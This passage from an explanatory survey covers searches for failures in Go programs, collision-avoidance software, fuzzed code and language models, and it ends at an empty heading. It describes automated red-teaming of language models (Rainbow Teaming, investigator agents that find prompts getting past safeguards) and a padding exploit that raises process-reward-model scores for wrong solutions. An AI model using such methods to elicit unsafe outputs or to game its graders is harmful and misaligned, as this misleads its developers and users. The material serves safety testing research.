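The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that the 65% in the top row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attack on the nine-round defence won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But training a successful new adversary often took only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender, and none of the defences made KataGo as hard to exploit in this way as a human player.

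The gift attack exposed a new kind of failure. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. All the other attacks in the table are versions of the cyclic attack, with rings of different shapes and different stones inside. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but they were apparently separate problems for the networks, since training on some of them didn't protect against the next. A person who recognises a type of failure can predict new examples of it, but retraining a system on known examples may not fix the rest.

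The transformer experiment also tested Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. The transformer had the same weakness, so convolution probably isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots. Nobody has confirmed the cause, although the failure itself is clearly described.

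### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, examined prototypes of ACAS X, which was then under development to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large aircraft carry. The software tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. A simple search for near collisions would be of little use, because one pilot can always swerve into the other at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely path to a near collision:

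$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a near collision at time } T.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the encounter after $t$ seconds and $x_t$ is whatever happens next by chance, in this case the pilots' manoeuvres. For encounters between two aircraft, $p$ comes from a statistical model based on radar records of American airspace.

They solved this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Each second, the program receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$. At the end, it receives a bonus if there was a near collision, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. The penalty shrinks as the misses get narrower, which leads the program towards near collisions. Once it reaches them, the logarithms make it prefer the likelier paths. For example, three manoeuvres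 with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 earn $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$, while probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 earn $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$.

ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see or set. They got around this by having the learner choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the learner can return to any moment by replaying the seeds up to that point, then try something different. It keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried and, at each branch, picks the seed with the highest value of

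$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after choosing that seed, $N$ is the number of visits to the branch and $n$ is the number of times the learner has chosen the seed there. The second term favours seeds it has rarely tried.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

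The search produced a set of flight paths, and Lee and colleagues grouped the near collisions by hand. In one group, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react to the first instruction. An aircraft told to climb because it was above the other was therefore below it by the time it began climbing. Other groups involved very fast turns and descents, pilots who first did the opposite of their instructions, and sudden swerves. The researchers considered most of these extremely unlikely. Real swerves would be even rarer than in the model, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive.

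The most important group of encounters involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each pair settles which one climbs and which descends. If one aircraft gets conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they fly around it. In these encounters, all three got conflicting messages and the system gave them the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

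The developers already knew about this problem when Lee and colleagues reported it, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The type was therefore unlisted only in the sense that the search had no information about coordination messages. Rediscovering a known problem still shows that the method can find a serious flaw without help.

A variant of the method runs two simulators side by side and rewards paths on which one system fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues searched for failures of ACAS X alone and of TCAS alone, examining 27,000 paths for each. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the 28 reflected a deliberate trade-off in ACAS X, which waits longer before alerting pilots. This avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

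Grouping thousands of paths by hand is impractical. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, developed a decision tree that sorts encounters by readable statements about what happens over time, such as "at some point, the advisory is active and the pilot is responding". Each group is described by the statements that lead to it. An engineer can check new encounters against these statements more easily than against a general impression of similarity.

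### What the cases share and how far they generalise

In all three cases, the score did not describe the type of failure that the search found. It measured the size of a change, the result of a game or the likelihood of a flight path. People identified the type of failure afterwards, and their evidence for it varied. Szegedy and colleagues tested their category on other networks, and Pelrine tested his by playing. Most of the ACAS X groups are based on similarities between encounters, although the developers could confirm the coordination problem from their knowledge of the design.

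The searches also differed in how they treated likelihood. The attacks on classifiers and Go programs did not account for how often their inputs would come up in normal use, and they exposed weaknesses that years of normal use had not. Adaptive stress testing favoured likely paths, and the developers already knew about the most important failure it found. This fits the worry that engineers have often already thought of the likely failures, but a single case is weak evidence.

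These cases do not show how often such searches succeed. They are well known because the searches found something, and a team whose search finds nothing new has little to publish, so we don't know how many searches failed. Disappointing results are occasionally published. *DeepSafe* (2017), for example, reported that experts on ACAS Xu considered the counterexamples it had found to be border cases of little interest.

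The Go papers together describe at least 18 trained adversaries. Sixteen used some version of the cyclic attack, one used the passing trick and one used the gift attack. This count is not a fair estimate of how often a fresh search finds something new, because most of the 16 started from an adversary that already used the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues started two adversaries from an earlier version that had not yet learned it. One learned the gift attack, and the other learned the cyclic attack.

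## Steering a search towards new behaviour

The adversaries trained against Go programs mostly repeated the cyclic attack, partly because many began training from an earlier version of it. But a search that maximises a single score tends to repeat itself even when it starts from scratch.

Such a search usually keeps its best inputs so far, makes small changes to them, and keeps any change that raises the score. Suppose a system has two types of failure, one scoring up to 0.9 and the other up to 0.6, and the search keeps its ten best inputs. Once it has ten variants of the worse failure, all scoring above 0.85, it discards any example of the milder one, and every input it tries after that descends from those ten. The search gives a good lower bound on the worst case $M$, but its ten entries are a poor list of leads because they all point to the same problem. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating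 search spaces by mapping elites*, note that researchers have tried many ways of spreading such searches out, such as making more random changes when progress stalls. The searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

A single score can also lead a search away from its target. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. When they scored each network by how close the robot finished to the exit, the search solved the harder of two mazes in only 3 of 40 runs. That maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it. Choosing networks at random did about as well, with 4 successes. When they ignored the exit and instead rewarded robots for finishing where no earlier robot had finished, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

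Searches for failures can have the same problem. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stayed high until just before the capture, so that estimate would have given a search almost no guidance.

Changing what the search keeps can steer it towards new behaviour. The most successful tools for testing ordinary software keep any input that makes the program run new code.

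### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Most runs of a program either crash or don't, and a score with only two values gives a search nothing to climb. Coverage-guided fuzzers get round this by using the program's own code to measure progress. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes how one widely used fuzzer works:

1. Take a saved input from a queue, which at first holds a few examples from the user.
2. Trim it to the smallest file that makes the program behave the same way.
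3. Make many changed copies, for example by flipping bits, deleting blocks, or overwriting numbers with awkward values such as zero or the largest integer.
4. Run the program on each copy and record the path it takes through the code.
5. Add the copy to the queue if it did something in the code that no earlier input had done.
6. Go back to step 1.

To record the path, AFL++ adds a few instructions at each branch point when it compiles the program. These count how often the program moves from one block of code to another. Each such transition is called an edge. Edges distinguish a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E from a run through A, B, D, C, E, although both visit the same blocks. An older design document, AFL++'s *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz*, explains that security flaws come more often from an unexpected transition than from reaching a new block. The fuzzer also sorts the counts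 into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), so it saves the first input that makes a loop run twice, but not one that only raises the number of passes from 47 to 48.

Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. A fuzzer that writes four random bytes on each run passes all the checks about once in 4.3 billion runs, or once in 99 days at 500 runs a second. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the first file with a correct first byte, because that file reaches the second check. If the fuzzer then changes one random byte of the latest saved file on each run, it needs about 1,024 runs per check (4 positions times 256 values). It needs about 4,096 runs, or eight seconds, to pass all four.

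The design document reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files. Starting from a dummy text file and running for a comparable number of cycles, blind fuzzing reached 265 edges and AFL's full method reached 2,597. Keeping inputs only when they reached new blocks gave 1,130. Some earlier fuzzers evolved a single input to cover as much code as possible, which did hardly better than blind fuzzing in these tests. A queue can hold separate files for features of a format that never occur together.

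### Oracles that need no specification of the feature

A fuzzer needs an oracle to detect that something has gone wrong, because reaching new code doesn't show this. Several general oracles work without a specification of the feature under test.

The simplest failure to detect is a crash. An image decoder shouldn't crash on a malformed image, even if nobody has defined the correct output for that image. AFL++ also reports hangs, which by default are runs that exceed a time limit of at least one second.

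Many serious errors do not stop a program from running. The Fuzzing Project's *Beginner's Guide to Fuzzing* gives the example of a program that stores two numbers in an array and then reads a third. The program may carry on with whatever value was in the next piece of memory. A memory checker catches this with checks that the compiler adds when it builds the program. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* describes one that detects reads and writes outside a permitted area and uses of memory the program has already released. This checker typically halves the program's speed. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) report in *AddressSanitizer* that the tool had found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser.

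Another general oracle is disagreement between two programs that should agree. *Csmith testing* (Cuoq, 2012) describes the standard version, which dates from 1998. The tester generates a program, compiles it with two compilers, runs both compiled versions and compares the results. A difference shows that at least one compiler is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers this way with random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

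This oracle assumes that the two programs should agree. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two compilers can differ without either being wrong. Some of the differences Lee and colleagues found between ACAS X and TCAS likewise reflected a deliberate design choice. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because two compilers can make the same mistake.

These oracles are useful for discovery because their rules apply to almost any program, so they can flag failures in features the tester has never thought about. But they miss the many hazards that break no such rule. For example, the anti-theft device that disabled rental cars on the Washington ferries neither crashed nor misused memory.

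### Flaws that survive years of fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz, a free service from Google, runs fuzzers continuously on more than 1,300 open-source projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, report that it has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. Serious flaws have still survived in projects it has tested for years.

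Google (2024) describes 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. AI models found them by writing new fuzz targets, the short programs that pass a fuzzer's data to a particular function. One flaw, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. The existing targets could not have reached it because they limited the input set $X$, just as a simulator without standing water does.

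Another flaw was in a cJSON function that already had a fuzz target. A line of code can run safely with one set of values and fail with another. If the failing run follows edges the fuzzer has already covered, the fuzzer gets no signal that it is nearing a failure. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, relays a later report that three of the OpenSSL flaws dated from 1998–2000. By the time of that report, fuzzers had spent millions of hours of processor time on the code.

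Edges still have an advantage over a list of failure types, because they come from the program and nobody has to think of them beforehand. But code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so the first prompt to a language model already executes almost all of the code that later prompts will. To steer a search towards new behaviour, someone has to decide how to describe behaviour and which differences count as new.

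### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Lehman and Stanley called their solution to the maze novelty search. It uses a descriptor $b(x)$, a short list of numbers that summarises what happened when the system ran on input $x$. In the maze, this was the robot's final position. The novelty of $x$ is the average distance from its descriptor to the $k$ nearest ones that the search has on record:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(b(x), b(\mu_i)\big),$$

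where $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are the inputs with those descriptors. The search makes changed copies of the most novel inputs and permanently records any whose novelty exceeds a threshold. This takes far less work than trying every input, because a huge number of different networks leave the robot in the same place.

Like novelty search, a coverage-guided fuzzer saves inputs because they are new and relies on a separate oracle to detect failures. This approach works less well when there are endless ways to be new. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) points out that novelty search can then keep generating new outcomes, few of which are relevant. In a flight simulator, for example, it could keep finding new but safe flight paths forever.

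Quality-diversity search addresses this by looking for inputs that are both different from one another and high-scoring. The best-known algorithm is Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score $f$ and a few descriptor dimensions, and divides each dimension into ranges, which produces a grid. The algorithm then fills an archive with at most one input per cell:

1. Run some random inputs, and record the score and descriptor of each. Put each input in the cell that matches its descriptor, keeping only the highest-scoring one in each cell.
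2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its input.
3. Run the copy and record its score and descriptor.
4. If the matching cell is empty, or its occupant has a lower score, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the time or computing budget runs out.

MAP-Elites compares each input only with others in the same category. Suppose a tester sorts simulated aircraft encounters by the number of aircraft, two or three, and by whether a pilot swerves suddenly. If swerves cause the closest near collisions, a search for the highest score will return mostly encounters with swerves. MAP-Elites would also keep the worst three-aircraft encounter without a swerve, even if its score was low. The coordination problem in ACAS X could appear in that category, but the tester would have needed to think of sorting encounters by the number of aircraft.

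Searching all the cells together also helps, because an input from one may need only a small change to become a strong input for another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

An empty cell may mean either that no input belongs there, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight, or that the search failed to find one. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With ten ranges per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and six give a million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) proposed dividing the space into a fixed number of regions instead, whatever the number of dimensions.

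MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a tester can directly produce an input for any chosen cell. Mouret and Clune note that the tester could then work through every cell.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to red-teaming language models. Its archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each cell held one prompt.

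At each step, the program picked a stored prompt and a different cell to aim for. One language model, the mutator, rewrote the prompt first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style. The program dropped the result if it was too similar to the original. Otherwise the target model answered it, and a judge model compared the answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in that cell. The cell kept whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

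Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare answers instead of grading them because language models agree with people more often on comparisons. Grades also have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a worse failure can't score any higher. A search that maximises a grade may also learn to exploit the grader's quirks. The program swapped the order of the answers and took a majority vote to reduce the effect of order on the judge's choice.

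After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, which were among the safest public models of the time. Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B gave unsafe answers to 98%. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The search did worse when it ignored stored prompts or rewrote them only within their own cells. Loria's *Quality Diversity Algorithms* notes that Meta used Rainbow Teaming to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, and that Google used MAP-Elites in AlphaEvolve, a system for finding new mathematical results.

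Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, which runs an input and then measures which cell it belongs to. Rainbow Teaming instead chooses the cell first and files the new prompt there without checking that it fits. This avoids errors from an unreliable classifier and lets the search concentrate on cells with weak prompts. But if an answer shows an unlisted kind of harm, the archive stores it under a listed kind, and only if the judge considers it worse than the answer it replaces. The 92% success rate shows that the models failed in most of the combinations the designers had named, but it does not measure failures in any others.

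### Groups without a fixed grid

A search could instead form its groups from the inputs it finds. However, *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), an earlier paper from outside red-teaming, notes that one such method produces uneven groups that vary from run to run.

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Shelar and Desell tested this approach on prompts for a Llama model. Their program groups similar prompts into "species" and uses the groups to choose which prompts to combine and rewrite. They compared two measures of similarity. MiniLM converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and compares those numbers. The other measure uses a language model to predict whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with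 two ways of forming groups. Leader-based grouping gathers prompts around the highest-scoring one, while chain-based grouping links neighbouring prompts, so a group can spread from one to the next.

Before running new searches, they grouped the same 3,139 prompts in all four ways:

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Groups | Share of grouped prompts in the largest group | Prompts off their group's topic |
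|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Leader | 356 | 6% | 0.14% |
| MiniLM | Chain | 167 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 2% | 6.6% |
| Implication | Chain | 10 | 96% | 80.6% |

The bottom row shows how chains can group prompts that have nothing in common. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in the same group.

Shelar and Desell then ran each configuration ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. The implication measure with chains ended with a median of two groups, but its median score for the 50 most successful prompts tied for the highest. MiniLM with leaders ended with 89 groups and a lower score. The differences between the grouping methods were too uncertain to rank them. In every configuration, the top 50 prompts became more alike during the search, so a large number of groups is poor evidence that a search has found different failures.

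Without the grid, the searches still depend on their designers' choices. The similarity measure determines which prompts count as different, and both measures used compare the wording of prompts, not the behaviour of the target model. Two prompts that share no wording can therefore count as different even if they trigger the same failure. The searches also started from 50 prompts in existing collections of harmful questions and scored answers in a single category of harm.

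### Padding in process reward models

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (August 2026), Shihab and Afrin used a much smaller grid and examined closely what the grid contributed. Process reward models score each step of a written solution, such as the working for a maths problem. Developers use the scores to choose between candidate solutions and to train the models that write them. If a wrong solution can get a higher score than a right one, training may teach a model to write wrong solutions.

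Let $x$ be a problem together with a solution. Let $q(x)$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S(x)$ be the solution's overall score, between 0 and 1. An edit $\tau$ turns $x$ into $\tau(x)$. Shihab and Afrin define the exploit gain as

$$\ell(x, \tau) = \mathbf{1}\{q(x) = 1,\ q(\tau(x)) = 0\} \cdot \max\big(S(\tau(x)) - S(x),\ 0\big).$$

The first factor is 1 if the edit turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. An edit that does this while raising the score from 0.70 to 0.75 has an exploit gain of 0.05. If the answer stays correct or the score falls, the gain is zero. A program checks the answers by exact match, without relying on another model's judgement.

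The search targeted Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and tried 45 edits on each of 107 correct solutions to school maths problems. Its archive was a grid of five kinds of edit, each in five sizes. The edits added a confident but unjustified conclusion, padded the solution with plausible checking steps, stated the wrong result in formal mathematical language, changed the final number to a nearby one, or repeated the wrong answer several times.

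The model scores individual steps, so its users have to combine those scores into an overall score. When Shihab and Afrin took the average, the search found 44 exploits, with a maximum gain of 0.294. When they took the lowest step score, it found one. Padding was the main method, and adding high-scoring steps can raise an average but not a minimum.

Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar{u}$. The overall average changes by

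$$\frac{k\bar{r} + m\bar{u}}{k + m} - \bar{r} = \frac{m}{k+m}(\bar{u} - \bar{r}),$$

so padding raises it whenever the added steps score above the existing average. The lowest score becomes $\min(r_{\min}, u_{\min})$, which can't exceed $r_{\min}$.

A correct solution might have four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, for an average of 0.7. Replacing the last step with a wrong answer that scores 0.3, then adding four checking steps that score 0.9 each, raises the average to 0.75, an exploit gain of 0.05. With minimum scoring, the same change lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.3, so there is no gain.

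At first Shihab and Afrin thought the padding had to sound like a convincing check. They tested this with five cruder edits, each of which also made the final answer wrong. Two of the edits, which added empty filler or restated the problem's goal, produced all 47 exploits. The other three, which altered a number in the working, dropped a step or swapped the numbers in a calculation, produced none. So any harmless-looking filler can work, provided the model scores it above the solution's average. The search had found examples, but the control experiment and the algebra turned them into a failure type that an engineer can use to predict new cases.

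The 44 exploits occupied ten of the 25 cells, but most worked in the same way, so the number of occupied cells is a poor measure of how many types of failure the search found. The number of exploits can be even more misleading. Against another model, from the RLHFlow project, the search found 645 exploits under average scoring and filled every cell, but the largest gain was only 0.005. On harder problems from the MATH-500 collection, minimum scoring reduced the number of exploits on the Qwen model only from 41 to 19, while the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

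### What the archive's diversity contributed

Shihab and Afrin gave other search methods the same budget of 45 edits per solution. A search that maximised only the exploit gain found exploits in 12% of the cells, MAP-Elites found them in 40%, and both random edits and trying every cell in turn found them in 48%. The single-score search concentrated on a few kinds of edit, as expected. But the grid had only 25 cells and the testers could produce an edit for any of them, and Mouret and Clune themselves favour working through the cells in such a case.

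The archive also didn't improve the repair. Shihab and Afrin used exploits from one half of the problems to retrain the Qwen model to score each wrong solution below the correct one. They then ran a new search on the other 54 problems. Before the repair, 8 of these had an exploit. Afterwards 2 to 4 did, depending on the random seed, and the maximum gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The repaired model was better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but it scored both higher than before, which made its scores less accurate estimates of correctness.

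Retraining on exploits from random search, from trying every cell, or from the strongest attacks alone left exploits on 2 of the 54 problems each time, which matched the archive's best result. Retraining on ordinary examples changed nothing. The improvement therefore came from training on exploits rather than from the archive's variety. All 20 exploits in the archive used for this repair were padding, which makes this less surprising. The result might differ for a system with several unrelated failures.

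### What coverage of an archive can certify

The archive's remaining advantage is its record of where the search has been, and Shihab and Afrin worked out what guarantees such a record can support. They separate three measures that are easy to confuse: the share of cells the search has visited, the share in which it found an exploit, and the share with an upper bound proved after repair. Only proved bounds count towards a guarantee, because a visited cell without a known exploit may still contain one, and repairing one exploit doesn't repair its whole cell.

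Define the severity of a cell as the largest exploit gain that any edit in it can produce. Suppose that after repair a fraction $\rho$ of the cells have severity at most $\varepsilon$, and that no other cell exceeds $U$, including any increase that the retraining itself caused. Then

$$\text{average severity} \leq \rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)U,$$

and at most a fraction $1 - \rho$ of the cells have severity above $\varepsilon$. With 20 of 25 cells repaired, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $U = 0.30$, the average is at most $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.076$, and at most a fifth of the cells exceed 0.02. This average counts every cell equally, so it gives the expected severity in use only if every cell comes up equally often.

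No such result holds for the worst cell. Suppose all 25 cells have severity 0.30 and a perfect repair brings 24 of them to zero. Coverage is 96%, but the worst case is still 0.30. Covering a fraction $\rho$ of the cells therefore does not guarantee that the worst failure shrinks to $1 - \rho$ of its former size.

Shihab and Afrin also tested this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair reduced the severity of every cell the search reached to 0.017.

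| Cells covered | Worst severity remaining | $1 - \rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| 55% | 0.954 | 0.45 |
| 82% | 0.954 | 0.18 |
| 96% | 0.616 | 0.04 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.017 | 0 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% didn't reduce the worst severity. At 96% it was still 0.616, about fifteen times the value expected under the proportional rule.

A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of distance between attacks. Suppose testers have shown that the exploit gain is at most $\varepsilon$ on every attack in a finite audited set. Let $r$ be the greatest distance from any possible attack to its nearest audited one, and let $L$ be a limit on how much the gain can change per unit of distance. Any attack then lies within $r$ of an audited attack with a gain of at most $\varepsilon$, and the gain can rise by at most $L \cdot r$ over that distance. So

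$$\text{worst case} \leq \varepsilon + L \cdot r.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues require this kind of bound at level 8 of their scale, but $L$ and $r$ are hard to find. To know $L$, a tester needs an upper limit on the rate of change between any two possible attacks, including attacks nobody has tried. The largest rate that Shihab and Afrin observed was 0.46, which shows only that $L$ is at least 0.46. To know $r$, a tester needs a description of the whole set of possible attacks and a distance measure that accounts for both the problem and the wording of the edit.

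Their distance depended only on the kind and size of the edit. With an assumed $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, auditing 20 of the 25 cells left $r$ at 1 and gave a figure of $0.02 + 0.46 \times 1 = 0.48$, higher than any gain the search had found. Auditing all 25 reduced $r$ to zero and the figure to 0.02, but only because this distance treats all edits in a cell as identical. Shihab and Afrin present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee.

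Both $L$ and $r$ are easier to control for some other systems. In randomized smoothing, the added noise limits how fast the classifier's probabilities can change, and this limit serves as $L$. For inputs that are lists of numbers, a tester can calculate $r$, but keeping it small can take a huge number of tests. Dividing each of ten dimensions into ten ranges and auditing the centre of every cell takes ten billion tests. Text is harder because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If distance is the number of changed words, $L$ may have to be so large that the bound is useless.

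Even a complete audit of the 5×5 grid would have covered only the kinds of edit its designers listed. The search did produce a surprise within those limits, since they had included padding as a form of deception and learned that empty filler also worked. But it generated no other kinds of edit. In a broader search, an unfamiliar failure would still have to share a cell with familiar ones, and a higher-scoring example could replace it. Shihab and Afrin's algebra shows that deleting the lowest-scoring step of a solution can raise its minimum score, so minimum scoring gives no general protection. The grid had no row for deleting steps, so a longer search of the same 25 cells would not have found this attack.

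## Searching language models for categories of failure

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) tested a chatbot by having another language model write the questions and a classifier pick out the harmful replies. This produced tens of thousands of failures, including offensive remarks, leaked training data, and replies that wrongly told users to contact real phone numbers.

Much of the work since then has tried to raise the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the target model to do what the attacker wanted. For example, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small public model, to write attacks for any goal a tester states in plain language. A judge model grades the target's answers against a rubric for that goal. The evaluation measures attack success on goals that did not appear in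 training.

This suits a developer who already has a list of things the target must never do. If the success rate for one goal rises from 40% to 80%, the developer learns that a safeguard is weaker than it looked, but has no new kind of failure to add to the list. To find one, a search has to leave either the inputs or the behaviour unspecified. It can look for unfamiliar inputs that cause a known unwanted behaviour, or it can start from plausible situations and see what the model does.

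### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a language model, called the investigator, to write a prompt that would produce a given response. Let $p_m(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the target model $m$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The investigator is given $y$, writes $x$, and receives the reward $\log p_m(y \mid x)$. Once trained, it can write prompts for many different responses, so testers don't need a new search for each one.

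Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but collecting responses to known prompts is easy. In the first stage of training, the team therefore gave the target ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from the response. This taught it to write prompts on roughly the right topic. In the second stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each response, and the team trained it to prefer the ones with higher rewards.

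Some runs then settled on a single trick, which was to ask the target to repeat the response. This earns a high reward but reveals little, since anyone would expect a language model to repeat a phrase on request. Li and colleagues therefore trained investigators in rounds and changed the reward to

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid y),$$

where $p_{\text{earlier}}$ is a weighted average of the investigators from previous rounds and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

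Suppose the target gives the wanted response with probability 0.9 after a "repeat after me" prompt and 0.2 after a less direct one. The original rewards are −0.11 and −1.61, so the first prompt ranks higher. Suppose also that earlier investigators would write the first prompt one time in a hundred and the second one time in a billion. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new rewards are 0.36 and 0.46, so the second prompt ranks higher.

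The next investigator found other strategies, such as beginning with a topic or heading that leads naturally to the response. For instance, to get the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", it wrote the start of a J. K. Rowling quotation and let the target finish it.

This is similar to novelty search but doesn't require choosing a descriptor. An investigator that has learned to generate prompts that request repetition assigns a fairly high probability to any such prompt, so the penalty applies to the strategy as well as to the exact prompts it has already written.

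For behaviours described in words, the method first looks for a response that fits the description and then for a prompt that elicits it. On a subset of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the investigators succeeded on every request against Llama 3.1 8B and on 98% against the larger Llama 3.3 70B. They got the target to state falsehoods in 85% of attempts and to show aberrant behaviours, which the team took from a psychology manual, in over 80%.

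In all these tests the team supplied the behaviours, so the search could only have discovered new strategies for eliciting them. A developer could use these strategies to find out which ways past a safeguard still work. They are less informative about what ordinary users will encounter, because few people would type half a quotation for a model to finish.

### Searching over categories of questions

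In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for failures that ordinary users would run into. Fixed sets of test questions are too small to catch rare failures, while searching over individual prompts tends to find finely tuned wording that no user will type. Their method instead searches over written descriptions of question categories, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

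A category can matter even if few questions fall into it. Suppose one question in 100,000 falls into a category, and the model misbehaves on 30% of those questions. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would then produce about 300 failures a day.

This search returns a description that is close to a failure type, since anyone who reads it can write new questions that are likely to cause failures. Most searches return only inputs, so Lee and colleagues, for example, had to sort their near collisions by hand. Unlike the cells in Rainbow Teaming's archive, the categories don't have to be listed in advance, because a model writes them during the search.

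The method needs two generators that imitate what people actually ask. To train them, the team collected 1.4 million opening messages from public collections of chats and similar data, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message in ten short sentences about its tone, style, content and format. From this data, one generator learned to write plausible categories, and the other learned to write plausible questions within a given category.

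The team then needed a score for how badly an answer breaks a principle. They used 12 principles from the document Anthropic published in 2023 to guide Claude's behaviour. Under these, an assistant should not:

- be sexist, racist or abusive, or discriminate by religion
- support illegal acts, unethical behaviour or cruelty
- endorse conspiracy theories
- imply that it has a body or a life history
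- threaten humanity or seek power for itself

For each principle, GPT-4.1 Mini compared two question-answer pairs at a time and judged which was worse. A scoring model trained on these comparisons gives each question $x$ and answer $y$ a violation score $r(x, y)$. If one pair scores $d$ points above another, the scoring model predicts that the judge would call it worse with probability $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, which is about 95% for a gap of three points. A score of zero has no special meaning, and scores for different principles are not comparable.

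A search for high scores can succeed by asking for bad behaviour outright. To prevent this, a filter model gives each question a score $h(x)$ for how innocent it is, and questions below a threshold $h_0$ get the lowest possible violation score:

$$r_h(x, y) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } h(x) \geq h_0 \\ r_{\min} & \text{if } h(x) < h_0. \end{cases}$$

The score of a category is the average over 16 questions from the query generator and the target's answers to them.

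### Two ways to search, and what they gained

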